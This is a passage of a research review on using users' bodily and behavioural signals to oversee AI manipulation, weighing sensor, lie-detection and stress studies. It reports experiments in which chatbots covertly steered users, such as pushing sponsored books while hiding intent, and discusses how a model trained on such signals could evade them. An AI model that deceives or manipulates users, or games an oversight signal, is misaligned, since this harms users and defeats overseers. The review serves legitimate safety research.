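# Physiological and behavioural signals from users as an oversight signal for AI manipulation

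## What would it mean to detect AI manipulation from the user's side?

AI systems that talk with people can change what those people believe and do, and some of that influence is manipulative. Most methods for detecting manipulation examine the system's output, instructions or internal workings. User-side detection instead examines the person, using sensors that record heart rate, sweating, pupil size or gaze, and phone or computer records of typing, scrolling and choices. Such data might serve as an oversight signal, a measurement that the people responsible for an AI system use to notice, evaluate or correct what it does. The relevant evidence comes from psychophysiology (the study of how mental states show up in the body), from research on lies, stress and the polygraph, and from recent experiments with chatbots.

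### A shopper with a smartwatch

Suppose a woman wearing a smartwatch asks a shopping assistant to help her pick a novel, and the company behind the assistant has instructed it to favour certain titles and hide that it is doing so. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested nearly this situation, without the smartwatch. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the books counted as sponsored. On an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books first, 22.4% of readers chose one, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. With a chatbot also instructed to conceal its intent, 40.7% did, and only 14.6% of its users reported noticing any bias.

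Much of the steering seems to have consisted of neglect. The conversations most likely to end in a sponsored choice were those in which the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. (This is an association; the researchers left the choice of tactics to the chatbot.)

The watch would record her heart rate, which would probably stay steady because nothing in the exchange is alarming. If it rose, an exciting plot summary or a walk to the kettle would be as good an explanation as the sales pitch. Heart-rate variability usually takes minutes of clean data to measure, and the median session in the experiment lasted only about eleven minutes. If the watch has skin-conductance electrodes, they might detect a moment of surprise. Tracking her eyes would take a headset or camera, which might show her gaze resting longer on the sponsored title, but she would look at it longer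 anyway because the concealing chatbot wrote on average 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others. No sensor would detect that the assistant had dismissed a better book in one dull line. The shop's logs would hold the most informative evidence, her choice, but interpreting it requires knowing which book she would have chosen with neutral advice, and the logs wouldn't show that.

She would probably be content, too. Readers who used the chatbots rated the experience higher than readers who used the search page did, and were about as likely to keep the book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead.

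### Manipulation, persuasion, deception and pressure

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons they could inspect and accept. Its opposite is rational persuasion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes as supplying facts and evidence, being open about the aim, and leaving the target free to deliberate.

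Deception deliberately causes false beliefs, and it can do so with true statements. The shopping assistant could describe every book accurately and still leave the reader believing that its advice was impartial. Pressure makes the consequences of refusing worse, or makes them seem worse, through threats, invented deadlines, guilt or the claim that everyone else has already agreed. At the extreme it becomes coercion, which *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents influencing one another, defines by threatened and imposed penalties. Akbulut and colleagues don't count coercion as manipulation, because it forcibly restricts a person's options. Including it is more useful for oversight, since nobody responsible for a chatbot would want to overlook a threat because it was made openly.

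Writers also differ over how much concealment matters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly links it to influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. By these definitions, another version of the bookshop experiment was hardly manipulation, because Salvi and colleagues warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". The chatbot used nearly the same tactics as it did without the warning, and 55.5% of these readers still chose a promoted book.

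Manipulation is hard for any sensor to detect from the user's body. Whether influence is manipulative depends on the truth of what the AI says, the goal behind the influence and the user's knowledge of that goal, and none of these is a bodily property. For example, an honest doctor who tells a patient to call an ambulance will raise the patient's pulse more than a dishonest bookseller is likely to raise a customer's.

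### Why look at the user at all?

One reason to look for signals from users is that analysing only the text can miss how much a conversation changes their beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice and measured how far each person's belief moved on a 100-point scale. In most versions, the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benign. The researchers then gave the conversations nine scores, using four published frameworks for judging manipulation and persuasion in text. Eight of the scores had no significant correlation with the size of the belief shift. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one.

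Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues found that in conversations about public policy, explicitly instructing the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%. The increase made no significant difference to what participants came to believe or do.

Both results show that a transcript gives a poor idea of how strongly a message affected a particular person. An offer of constant company, for example, may seem merely polite to one reader but draw in a lonely one. The results don't show that a transcript monitor (a program that looks for manipulation in the text of a conversation) misses manipulation, since a good argument can also change beliefs and a lie can fail to convince anyone. Measuring the user might reveal the message's effect without access to the system's hidden instructions and without relying on the user to notice anything.

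That last advantage is doubtful, because if people do not notice that an assistant is steering them, it is far from obvious that their bodies will react to it.

### How the sensors work, and how fast

Most of the bodily signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the organs without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch readies the body for action and its parasympathetic branch calms it, though activity in both can also rise or fall together. Arousal, meaning bodily activation through this system, rises with fear but also with effort, interest, excitement and movement.

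An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin and times the sharp spike that sets off each contraction. A watch shines light on the skin and infers each beat from the changing volume of blood underneath. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, describe this optical signal as much noisier, without sharp peaks, and worse when the wearer moves. The green light common in wearables is also more sensitive to skin colour than infrared light is. Parasympathetic activity changes heart rate within the same beat or the next one, while sympathetic activity takes about 1.7 seconds. Heart rate alone does not reveal which of them caused a change, because different mixtures of the two can produce the same rate.

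Heart-rate variability is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. At rest, the heart speeds up a little on each in-breath and slows on each out-breath, and researchers often treat a fall in this variation as a sign of stress. *Heart rate variability measurement and influencing factors* gives five minutes as the usual short recording, although one beat-to-beat measure can work from as little as ten seconds of electrocardiogram. Anything that changes breathing affects the result, and so does standing up. Quigley and colleagues advise against comparing recordings made while someone is speaking with a silent baseline, which is a problem for using the measure with voice assistants.

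Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes through the skin, and it changes with sweat gland activity. Two electrodes record a level that drifts over minutes, with quick responses on top of it. According to the standards that *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging* adopts, a response to an event starts after one to four seconds and peaks at three to six. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, the delay after a video began averaged 2.87 seconds, ranging from 1.96 seconds for one video to 4.04 for another.

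Electrodermal activity is best measured on the hand. *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* (Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues, 2025) cites 600 to 700 sweat glands per square centimetre on the palms, against 64 on the back and 20 on the chest. The wrist, where a watch sits, has done badly in tests. In *Development of a Small Footprint Device for Measuring Electrodermal Activity*, a base jump produced a clear rise at the palm and virtually no change at the wrist. *Wrist-Worn Sensor Validation for Heart Rate Variability and Electrodermal Activity Detection* reports no agreement between a wristband and finger electrodes in a driving study, though the finger signal was itself often flat or full of artefacts. Warmth also interferes, and *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* notes that sweating often begins before a person feels too hot. Even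 a clean recording cannot separate pleasant from unpleasant arousal, as *Psychophysiological research in real-world environments* points out.

Eye cameras record gaze (where someone looks and for how long) and pupil size. According to Mathôt's *Pupillometry* (2018), the pupil begins to narrow about 0.2 seconds after a light comes on, and it widens briefly after a sudden event, peaking between half a second and one second. It also narrows when the eyes focus on something near. Arousal and mental effort widen the pupil, but this effect is small compared with the response to light, so a change in screen brightness can mask it. Mathôt holds that anything that activates the mind widens the pupil, and that attempts to tie the widening to specific mental processes are doomed.

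Interaction traces record what a person does at a device: typing, mouse movement, scrolling, pauses, replies, choices and length of use. They need no extra hardware and arrive as fast as the person acts, which takes milliseconds for a keystroke and perhaps days for a purchase.

Commercial devices may also provide less data than these descriptions suggest. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used a virtual-reality headset that reported pupil size 120 times a second but heart rate only once a second, which is too coarse to measure heart rate variability. They treated both signals as ambiguous context, not as measurements of emotion.

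### From the AI's act to the overseer's decision

To judge an AI system from such readings, an overseer has to reason backwards through a chain of events. The AI does something that changes the user's mental state, which changes their body or behaviour. A sensor records that change, a classifier (a program that sorts readings into categories) turns the recording into an output, and a person or a rule determines the response.

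*Human-centered Behavioral and Physiological Security* (Alt, Hassib and Distler, 2023) proposes using part of this chain against phishing and weak passwords. It starts from a model in which bodily and behavioural reactions predict six user states, including attention, workload, fatigue and emotional state. "Being manipulated" is not one of the six, so an overseer would also have to infer what caused the user's state.

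The first link fails when the AI's act produces no distinctive mental state, as with the book that got one dull line. It can also fail when the state is distinctive. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations were exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons. If they hold up, a detector tuned to fear or guilt would go off most often when the manipulation was not working.

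Different mental states can also produce the same physical reaction. Alt and colleagues report that people's pupils widened more when they made up strong passwords than weak ones, so pupils can widen from mental effort even when there is no threat.

A sensor such as a wristband may miss a real reaction. Sensors can also record a reaction too late for anyone to tell what caused it. A skin response that peaks up to six seconds after its trigger is hard to match to one sentence in a reply that takes twenty seconds to read.

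In the phishing study that Alt and colleagues describe, mouse hover speed and the number of times the gaze rested on particular areas were significant indicators of whether a user had recognised a phishing email. Reliable prediction was harder than with passwords because both the emails and the people varied so much. The classifier also identified people who were aware of the trick, while an overseer most wants to find the people who were not.

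A detector can correctly report that a user is stressed and still lead an overseer to a bad decision. Someone asking a chatbot about her debts may be stressed before the first reply appears, and an overseer who attributes that stress to the chatbot will try to correct a fault that didn't cause it.

### Three uses with different demands

A live alarm for one user demands the most accuracy from the sensor, because it has to be right about this person in this conversation. Such an alarm could help a lot. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, and those who saw live disclosures shifted their beliefs 78% less toward that objective than those who did not. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment shows how much true alarms help but not how much harm false ones do. The disclosures also named the tactic, highlighted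 the wording and explained the incentive, which an alarm based on skin conductance could not do. The bare "Sponsored" label in the bookshop also lacked an explanation, and it had little effect.

A signal too weak to detect manipulation in one person can still be useful when averaged over many users. A developer evaluating a model could compare people who talk to it with a control group, as Akbulut and colleagues did for beliefs and actions with 10,101 participants. If manipulation raised skin conductance by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual unit for how much people vary, a detector judging one person at a time would be right about 52% of the time, even with the best possible threshold and an even mix of manipulated and unmanipulated people. A study with about 1,600 people in each group would have an 80% chance of finding the difference. But averaging removes only random noise. If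 the manipulative model is also livelier, its users will show more arousal however large the sample, so the control group needs to talk to an equally lively model that doesn't manipulate.

A developer could also use the signal in training, penalising the model when users show signs of pressure or rewarding it when they do not. Errors in the signal then do more damage than in an evaluation, because training reinforces any change that lowers the reading, including changes that leave the manipulation in place.

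### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of manipulated cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of unmanipulated cases that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of monitored cases that involve manipulation. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are manipulated. The counts below are hypothetical and cover 1,000 monitored conversations.

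| | Manipulation | No manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 40 of 50 manipulated conversations, a sensitivity of 80%, and leaves alone 855 of the other 950, a specificity of 90%. The base rate is 5%. Of the 135 alarms 40 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 30%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

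In a laboratory where half the conversations are manipulative, the same detector's positive predictive value rises to 89%, even though the detector is no better. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is also misleading. It is 89.5% in the table, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 95%.

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which conversations were manipulative. In an experiment, the researchers know this because they wrote the chatbot's instructions. But they still have to decide whether to count every attempt at manipulation or only those that influenced the user, and a sensor on the user could perform well under only one of these definitions.

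## Does the body react to being lied to?

When a chatbot covertly steered bookshop readers, few of them reported noticing any bias. A sensor would be most useful to people like these, who don't notice they are being steered. Some psychologists think people's bodies react to deception they haven't consciously noticed, at least when the deceiver is human. Researchers have tested this by measuring the people who hear lies or read false claims, whereas a polygraph measures the person suspected of lying.

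### The idea that the body notices first

People are barely better than chance at judging who is lying, with an average accuracy of about 54% over hundreds of experiments. They recognise 61% of truths but only 48% of lies, because they tend to believe what they hear.

In *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people detect more than these answers reveal. Calling someone a liar is risky because the accusation may be wrong, and even a correct one may end a friendship, but believing a lie is risky too. They propose that people react to lies with an unconscious threat response, and become consciously suspicious only when being fooled would do more harm than showing distrust. If so, someone who hears a lie and sincerely reports noticing nothing should still show bodily signs of threat.

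In 2016, the idea that being lied to affects the heart, skin and blood vessels was still mostly a prediction. Among other evidence, ten Brinke and colleagues cite brain scans in which the amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, became more active when people watched someone lie. In one study, this happened when participants watched a video of someone lying to them, but not when the person being lied to was somebody else. That result slightly strengthens the case for monitoring chatbot users. When a chatbot lies, the user is the one being lied to, so experiments with videos of strangers may underestimate the reaction.

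The simplest bodily sign to look for is a drop in finger temperature. Under threat, sympathetic nerves narrow the small blood vessels in the skin (vasoconstriction), so less warm blood reaches the fingertips and they cool. Van 't Veer, Stel and colleagues (2014), in *Registered report*, put the average delay at about 17 seconds. They also list other things that cooled fingers in earlier research, including electric shocks, threatening personal questions, social exclusion and the shower scene in *Psycho*. So even a reliable drop in temperature would show only that something unpleasant had happened.

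The best-known experiments on unconscious lie detection measured how fast people sorted words, not how their bodies reacted. In 2014 ten Brinke and two colleagues showed people interviews with suspects who all denied stealing $100, half of whom were lying. Participants could not tell who was lying. They then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into categories, just after a suspect's photograph had flashed up too briefly to see consciously. They sorted words about lying faster after a liar's face, and words about honesty faster after a truth-teller's.

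*Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a re-analysis of the data by Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg. They tried different reaction times as the cut-off for deciding whether a face and a word matched, and accuracy always stayed close to chance. They compared the problem to guessing people's sex from their weight. Men are heavier on average, but the distributions overlap so much that the guesses would often be wrong. A live alarm for one user would have the same problem.

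Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, doubts that unconscious lie detection worked well even on average. The unconscious scores in the two 2014 experiments were 0.32 and 0.27 standard deviations above chance, while people asked directly who is lying average about 0.41 across the literature. The unconscious scores looked good only because these participants' conscious answers were unusually bad, at −0.23 and −0.01.

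Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, criticise a different method, in which researchers ask people whether a speaker is, for example, thinking hard, and count "yes" as "lying". If liars do think harder, this works because the researchers chose a useful clue, and it doesn't require a hidden ability to detect lies. They cite a meta-analysis in which such indirect judgments were less accurate than direct ones in roughly 80% of studies. Measuring finger temperature avoids this objection, because nobody is told which clue to look for, but it still has the problem of overlapping distributions.

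Levine's more basic objection is that the signal is poor. The behaviours that reveal a lie vary from person to person and from one statement to the next, so neither conscious nor unconscious judgment has much evidence to use. He also holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Ten Brinke's tipping point framework predicts that the body of a listener who suspects nothing will still react to a lie, while Levine's view gives little reason to expect a reaction.

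### A tenth of a degree

Van 't Veer, Gallucci and colleagues (2015), in *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, tested both kinds of listener. Reviewers approved the hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers collected data, which left little room for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The final sample was 155 people with an average age of 21.

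Each participant wore a temperature sensor on one finger and watched four three-minute videos of people who were either lying or telling the truth about their identity. Before the first two videos, participants did not know the study was about lying. Afterwards, they rated how likeable and trustworthy each speaker was and said whether the speaker had told the truth. The researchers then told them that the same questions would follow the next two videos, so participants were forewarned that the speakers might be lying.

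The researchers had predicted that viewers' fingers would cool while they watched a liar. Fingers cooled whether viewers watched a liar or a truth-teller, so the relevant measure is the difference between the two. By the end of the videos, forewarned viewers' fingers were 0.077°C colder after a liar than after a truth-teller, as predicted. Without the warning, viewers' fingers were 0.101°C warmer after a liar than after a truth-teller.

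The statistical support for even this mixed pattern is weak. The test of whether the warning changed the effect of lying over time gave p = .060, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 6% of the time. The differences are also tiny. Fingers cooled by about a tenth of a degree over three minutes whoever was speaking, and the gap between men and women was 0.146°C. If the test is treated as a simple comparison within each person, a rough conversion suggests that about 56% of the 155 people would show the pattern and 44% would show its reverse.

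An earlier pilot study makes the pattern harder to believe. In 2014 van ’t Veer and colleagues reported on 108 people who watched similar videos. Before any warning, their fingers warmed during both kinds of video, perhaps because finger temperature had not yet stabilised. After the warning their fingers cooled, but more for truth-tellers than for liars, the opposite of both the prediction and the later result. The pilot's p-values look stronger (.010 for the equivalent test), but the model treated roughly 73,000 temperature readings, one per second per person, as nearly independent. Van ’t Veer and colleagues suggest that the pilot's warning may have been too weak to make people suspicious. That is possible, but a real effect on the body ought to depend less on the wording of the instructions.

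The warning always came before the third and fourth videos, so any change might have come from boredom, practice or sitting still for longer rather than from the warning.

Participants liked liars less than truth-tellers (4.71 against 5.07 on a seven-point scale) and trusted them less (4.62 against 4.97). The difference in liking did not clearly depend on the warning. Finger temperature did not predict liking, trust, or whether a participant correctly identified the liar. If participants did sense the deception, asking them how much they liked the speaker revealed it better than measuring their finger temperature.

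The unwarned half of the experiment matters more for AI oversight. People who ask an assistant to recommend a novel or explain a policy usually aren't checking for deceit, and a covertly manipulative system depends on that. In the unwarned half, an alarm triggered by cold fingers would, if anything, have flagged the honest speakers.

### Real liars and staged ones

Ten Brinke responds to results like these by arguing that the lies were too unimportant to produce a reaction. A student lying about his identity on video does not threaten the viewer. In 2019 she and two colleagues reported five experiments, three of which tested whether higher-stakes lies do produce a reaction.

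In the first experiment, 48 people watched liars and truth-tellers in real criminal cases and in mock crimes. The viewers showed more arousal and more vasoconstriction when watching real-crime liars than real-crime truth-tellers, but showed no such difference for the mock crimes. A second experiment with 169 people replicated the finding. In the third, 71 people reacted more strongly to game-show contestants who lied about their intention to cooperate for high stakes than to those who told the truth.

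This is the best evidence that the effect exists. It includes a replication and a second type of lie, and the failure with mock crimes fits the explanation and would account for some of the disappointing results elsewhere. But it doesn't establish that the viewers reacted to the deception itself. A person lying about a real crime may look frightened or cold, or may grieve unconvincingly, and any of these could unsettle a viewer who has no sense of being lied to. A liar's distress is a good clue for catching human liars but is of little use with a chatbot, which can write a false sentence in the same tone as a true one.

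The viewers may also have been suspicious already, even without a warning, because game-show contestants can profit by breaking a promise. People have less reason to distrust a recipe or a book recommendation.

The remaining two experiments, with 428 and 354 people, tested whether viewers could use their own reactions. People trained to attend to their bodily signals detected lies more accurately than a control group. The last experiment added a bogus training condition, and its results suggested that simply paying attention to oneself did not explain the gain. This is encouraging for users, but it is indirect evidence that a sensor would work, because the experiments measured success by people's judgments.

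Gunderson, ten Brinke and Sokol-Hessner (2023) asked whether the reaction depends on interoceptive accuracy, which is how well people sense their own internal bodily states. According to the summary in *Truth and Trust* (Nguyen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), people who were better at this showed stronger vasoconstriction when exposed to deception, but they were no better at saying who was lying. Ten Brinke's theory predicts this gap between body and judgment. The result also suggests that a sensor would work better on some people than on others, and the clearest signals might come from those already most aware of their bodies. Franz and von Luxburg, who had challenged the 2014 experiments, wrote a formal response to this study with Meyen, *Technical comment on Gunderson, ten Brinke, and Sokol-Hessner (2023)* (2024).

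The finger-temperature result has not held up. Rahal, Siebers and colleagues (2024) tested it again with thermal imaging in *Your lies don't leave me cold*. Their team included Ilja van Beest, who had also worked on the 2014 and 2015 studies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, finger temperature did not differ significantly between truthful and deceptive statements. Ratings of trust and liking did not separate liars from truth-tellers either, so the earlier experiment's seemingly solid result failed to replicate along with its doubtful one.

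### False claims with no liar in sight

Someone reading a chatbot's answer sees only text, so experiments on false written claims are closer to this situation than experiments with videos of suspects. Without a speaker to observe, the reader can only react to the claim itself, for example because it conflicts with something they know.

Nguyen and colleagues showed 28 people true and false statements about climate for eight seconds each. After 15 minutes of other tasks, participants rated 24 claims on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". A sensor on the upper arm recorded skin conductance and an optical pulse signal across 672 trials. The researchers trained several programs on data from 80% of the participants and tested them on the rest, to see whether the programs could identify false claims from the recordings alone.

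The best program used skin conductance and was right 65.7% of the time. It was tested on a fifth of the 28 participants, or about six people. The published error rates fit a test set of 143 trials, in which the program correctly labelled 60 of 78 true claims and 34 of 65 false ones. It caught 52% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 23% of the truths. Answering "true" every time would have been right 54.5% of the time, or on 16 fewer trials.

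The 143 trials aren't independent, because each person contributed about 24 of them. If they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 73%, and the advantage would be hard to attribute to chance. This result was also the best of eight combinations of program and signal. The other seven scored between 54% and 61%, and a neural network trained on the raw skin-conductance recordings was exactly as accurate on its test trials as always answering "true" would have been.

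The result may have another explanation, because the researchers tested the programs on new people but apparently not on new claims. Some sentences are longer, odder or harder to understand than others, and a program could learn how people's skin responds to those sentences without learning anything about falsehood. Testing the programs on claims absent from the training data would show whether this happened.

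The second task was closer to what an overseer needs, because the programs had to predict both whether a claim was true and whether the participant believed it. The counts below are again reconstructed from the published rates and are for the most accurate program, which also used skin conductance.

| Claim | Participant | Trials | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Believed it | 45 | 22 |
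| True | Did not believe it | 33 | 12 |
| False | Believed it | 36 | 16 |
| False | Did not believe it | 29 | 3 |
| Total | | 143 | 53 |

Overall accuracy was 37%, compared with 31.5% for always giving the most common answer. The third row shows the cases where someone believed a false statement. The program identified 16 of those 36 cases, but it applied the label "false and believed" 46 times, so about two in three of those labels were wrong.

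False claims that people *rejected* were the hardest to detect, at three out of 29 (fourth row). If the body registered a clash between a claim and what the reader knows, these should have been the easiest, since those readers had noticed something wrong. With so few trials this proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that skin conductance reveals falsehood.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that telling true from false in this way "appears tractable", which is optimistic given 16 extra correct answers. A sensor on the palm might have done better than one on the upper arm. But the task probably made detection easier, because the researchers had asked participants to judge whether each claim was true. They were therefore looking for falsehoods, unlike someone chatting with an assistant.

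Nguyen and Jiang (2025), in *Detecting Fake News Belief via Skin and Blood Flow Signals*, describe an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants and trials, but with programs trained to detect whether people believed a claim, whether or not it was true. The best accuracy was 67.8%, again from skin conductance. Labelling every claim "believed" would have scored about 57%. The published figures imply that the program correctly labelled about 79 of 81 believed claims but only 18 of 62 disbelieved ones, because it labelled most claims "believed".

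The programs were better at predicting whether the participant had seen the claim before. Their accuracy was 67.1%, while guessing would have scored around 50% because about half the claims were repeats. Skin conductance therefore improved on guessing by about 17 percentage points for familiarity, compared with 11 for truth and 11 for belief. Familiarity complicates the detection of manipulation because repeating a statement makes people more likely to believe it, whether or not it is true. A chatbot repeating a falsehood and a tutor repeating a fact would both make the user more familiar with the claim and more likely to believe it.

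Two other studies report stronger results. In *Detecting Lies* (2021), Chu, Rahman and colleagues recorded people watching videos with various degrees of falsehood and trained programs to predict the degree. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of labels that are correct, was 0.83 out of 1, again with skin conductance. They had little data and added artificially altered copies of recordings to the training set (augmentation). Programs trained this way often do worse on new people. The later climate study, which shares an author with this one, did test on new people. Its average F1 was about 0.65, on what looks like an easier task with only two possible answers. Chu and colleagues left the case of viewers who do not know that deception may occur for future work.

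The other study, by De Filippi and colleagues, measured people as they read real and fake news articles. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the fake articles produced more arousal, even though readers often failed to recognise them as false and were sometimes willing to share them. This is the most direct support for the idea that the body reacts to falsehoods people don't suspect. But invented news can be more shocking than real news, so unless the true and false articles were equally lurid, readers may have been reacting to the drama.

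### Deceiving the attackers

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and caused the victims no loss. Cybersecurity researchers have studied people who do lose time and effort when deceived. Defenders of a computer network can plant decoys, such as fake machines, that waste an intruder's time. *The Tularosa Study* ran a two-day exercise with more than 130 professional "red teamers", whom organisations hire to test their systems by attacking them. The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the attackers that it might. They also recorded the attackers' heart rate and skin conductance.

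*Physiological Response to Cyber and Psychological Deception* (Wymbs, Major and colleagues, 2024) analysed heart-rate variability and skin conductance from a two-day exercise of the same kind. Participants' stress responses were related to the conditions involving technical and psychological deception. The study is a useful complement to those of students watching videos because its participants were experts doing demanding work in a realistic setting.

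But decoys also make an attacker's job harder. Someone who spends an hour breaking into a worthless machine has reason to be stressed whether or not he realises it was a trap, and a slow, badly documented network might affect him the same way. Manipulation by an AI often makes the task feel easier, as it did for the bookshop's satisfied customers. Warnings about deception can also be stressful. In the Tularosa design, the group most like users of a manipulative assistant faced deceptive defences without being told about them. To show a hidden reaction to deception, that group would have to differ from people struggling equally hard against a network without decoys.

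### Would a chatbot's lie show up?

People's bodies probably react, on average, when they watch another person tell a serious lie. The 2019 experiments are reasonable evidence for this, although the reaction may be to the liar's manner rather than the lie. For everyday lies, the effect is very small or absent. When researchers measured it in degrees, it was about a tenth of a degree and changed direction between conditions, and a later study found no effect. For written claims, the best program that researchers tested on new people was 11 percentage points more accurate than always answering "true", and it used participants whose task was to look for falsehoods. The evidence that people react without being suspicious is weaker still, because finger temperature changed in the wrong direction and the fake-news result has a simple alternative explanation.

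A chatbot's lie should be harder to detect than any of these. Ten Brinke and colleagues say that the unconscious reaction requires perceptible cues, such as vocal uncertainty, pressed lips or a lack of detail, and they predict weaker reactions to lies with fewer cues. Text has no vocal or facial cues, and a language model can supply any amount of detail. If the theory is right, users of a fluent text chatbot are among the people least likely to show a reaction. A voice assistant or an animated character could have such cues, but only if its design or training produced them, and they would help only if they occurred more often with lies than with honest answers.

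The user's own knowledge is the other possible trigger. She might react when a chatbot contradicts something she is sure of, but she could then object without a sensor. If the falsehood concerns something she doesn't know, she has no knowledge for it to contradict. A chatbot can also mislead her with true statements and careful omissions, so that there is no false sentence for her to react to.

Forewarning everyone is one possible way round the problem, and anyone who agrees to wear a sensor because an assistant may be manipulative has in effect been warned, at least for the first few days. In van ’t Veer and colleagues' experiment, forewarned viewers' fingers did cool slightly more for liars. But these viewers also liked and trusted the speakers less overall, and the warning lowered trust by about as much as the difference in trust between a liar and a truth-teller.

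## Does the body react to pressure, persuasion and flattery?

Besides lying, a chatbot can manipulate people by threatening them, hurrying them, making them feel guilty, flattering them or leaving things out. Some of these tactics ought to affect the body more than a false statement does. The table gives the physical response each tactic should produce if the body simply reacts to what the person feels.

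| Tactic | Likely feeling | Expected bodily response |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, invented deadlines | Stress, often anger | Faster heart, more sweating, lower heart-rate variability |
| Guilt, induced anxiety | Distress | The same changes, probably smaller and slower |
| Flattery, emotional dependence | Pleasure or calm | A steady or slower heart; skin conductance hard to predict |
| Selective framing, omission | Nothing in particular | Nothing beyond the ordinary effects of reading |

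### Pressure in the laboratory

The Trier Social Stress Test is a well-established way to put people under social pressure. Participants prepare a speech, give it for five minutes to three trained judges, and do mental arithmetic. *Acute and delayed effects of THC on memories of stress* reports that the test raised heart rate, the stress hormone cortisol and feelings of distress well above their levels in a control task. In *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task*, skin conductance was clearly higher when people did a memory task under social evaluation, and the increase was about the same in people with high and low social anxiety.

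*A systematic scoping review identifying effective virtual reality stress tasks* (Sikora, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a virtual-reality version of the test, with no judges physically in the room, produces reactions comparable to the original's. An animated AI character could presumably do the same, but a text chatbot would probably be less able to. The review mentions earlier research that found being judged by others and having no control over the situation important for cortisol responses. Someone typing to an assistant may not care about being judged by it and can usually close the window, though an AI agent that controlled her files would be more frightening.

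Even in the Trier test, bodily stress often doesn't match felt stress. *Coping with Stress in Athletes* reports that only about a quarter of studies found a significant correlation between cortisol and reported stress. Small studies can miss a real correlation, and watches don't measure cortisol, but a sensor and a questionnaire may well identify different people as stressed.

Pressure can also provoke resistance. Psychologists call this reactance, an unpleasant, energised state that people enter when they feel someone is restricting their freedom, and which drives them to win it back. Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, asked students to imagine phoning a landlord about a flat. In one version, the landlord refused to rent to a student and hung up. In another, he refused but apologised and explained that he had had bad experiences with student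 tenants. A control group imagined getting the flat.

The curt refusal and the explained one made the students about equally angry. The curt one raised their heart rate while they were still reading, but the explained one raised it only later, while they answered questions about how they felt. Averaged over both periods, heart rate was 3.7 beats per minute above baseline after the curt refusal, 2.6 after the explained one and 0.9 in the control group. The 57 students were split into three groups, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

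If a chatbot invents a plausible reason for a restriction, the user's body might not react until she has moved on to the next message. Honest refusals are also a problem, because a chatbot that declines to write a student's coursework and explains why could raise her heart rate as much as one that makes up a deadline.

Real messages have had less effect on the body than the imaginary landlord. In *Psychophysiological Measures of Reactance to Persuasive Messages Advocating Limited Meat Consumption* (2019), Hanne Spelt and her colleagues showed 56 people who ate meat more than five times a week a three-minute video urging them to eat less of it. The video used either forceful commands or gentler language that stressed their freedom to choose. The commands made viewers angrier and more inclined to feel that their freedom was threatened, but heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin conductance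 did not differ significantly between the two groups. Anger averaged only 3.45 out of 7 among those who heard the commands, so stronger pressure might have produced a physical difference.

Heart rate rose by an average of 1.3 beats per minute during the videos and was about one beat per minute higher than during a neutral film on the same subject. The neutral film always came first, so the order may have contributed to the difference. People's earlier intentions explained 11.2% of the variation in reactance, and adding heart measures raised this to 20.1%. Unexpectedly, people whose heart rate rose more tended to report *less* reactance. The heart measures weren't significant on their own, and the researchers want to see the result replicated.

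### A lock that doesn't open for frightened people

Research on coercion has produced much more impressive numbers. In *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* (2010), Gupta and Gao proposed generating an encryption key partly from the user's skin conductance, so that a robber who threatened a bank manager would get the wrong key. They couldn't threaten participants with real violence, so they tried to frighten 39 students in other ways.

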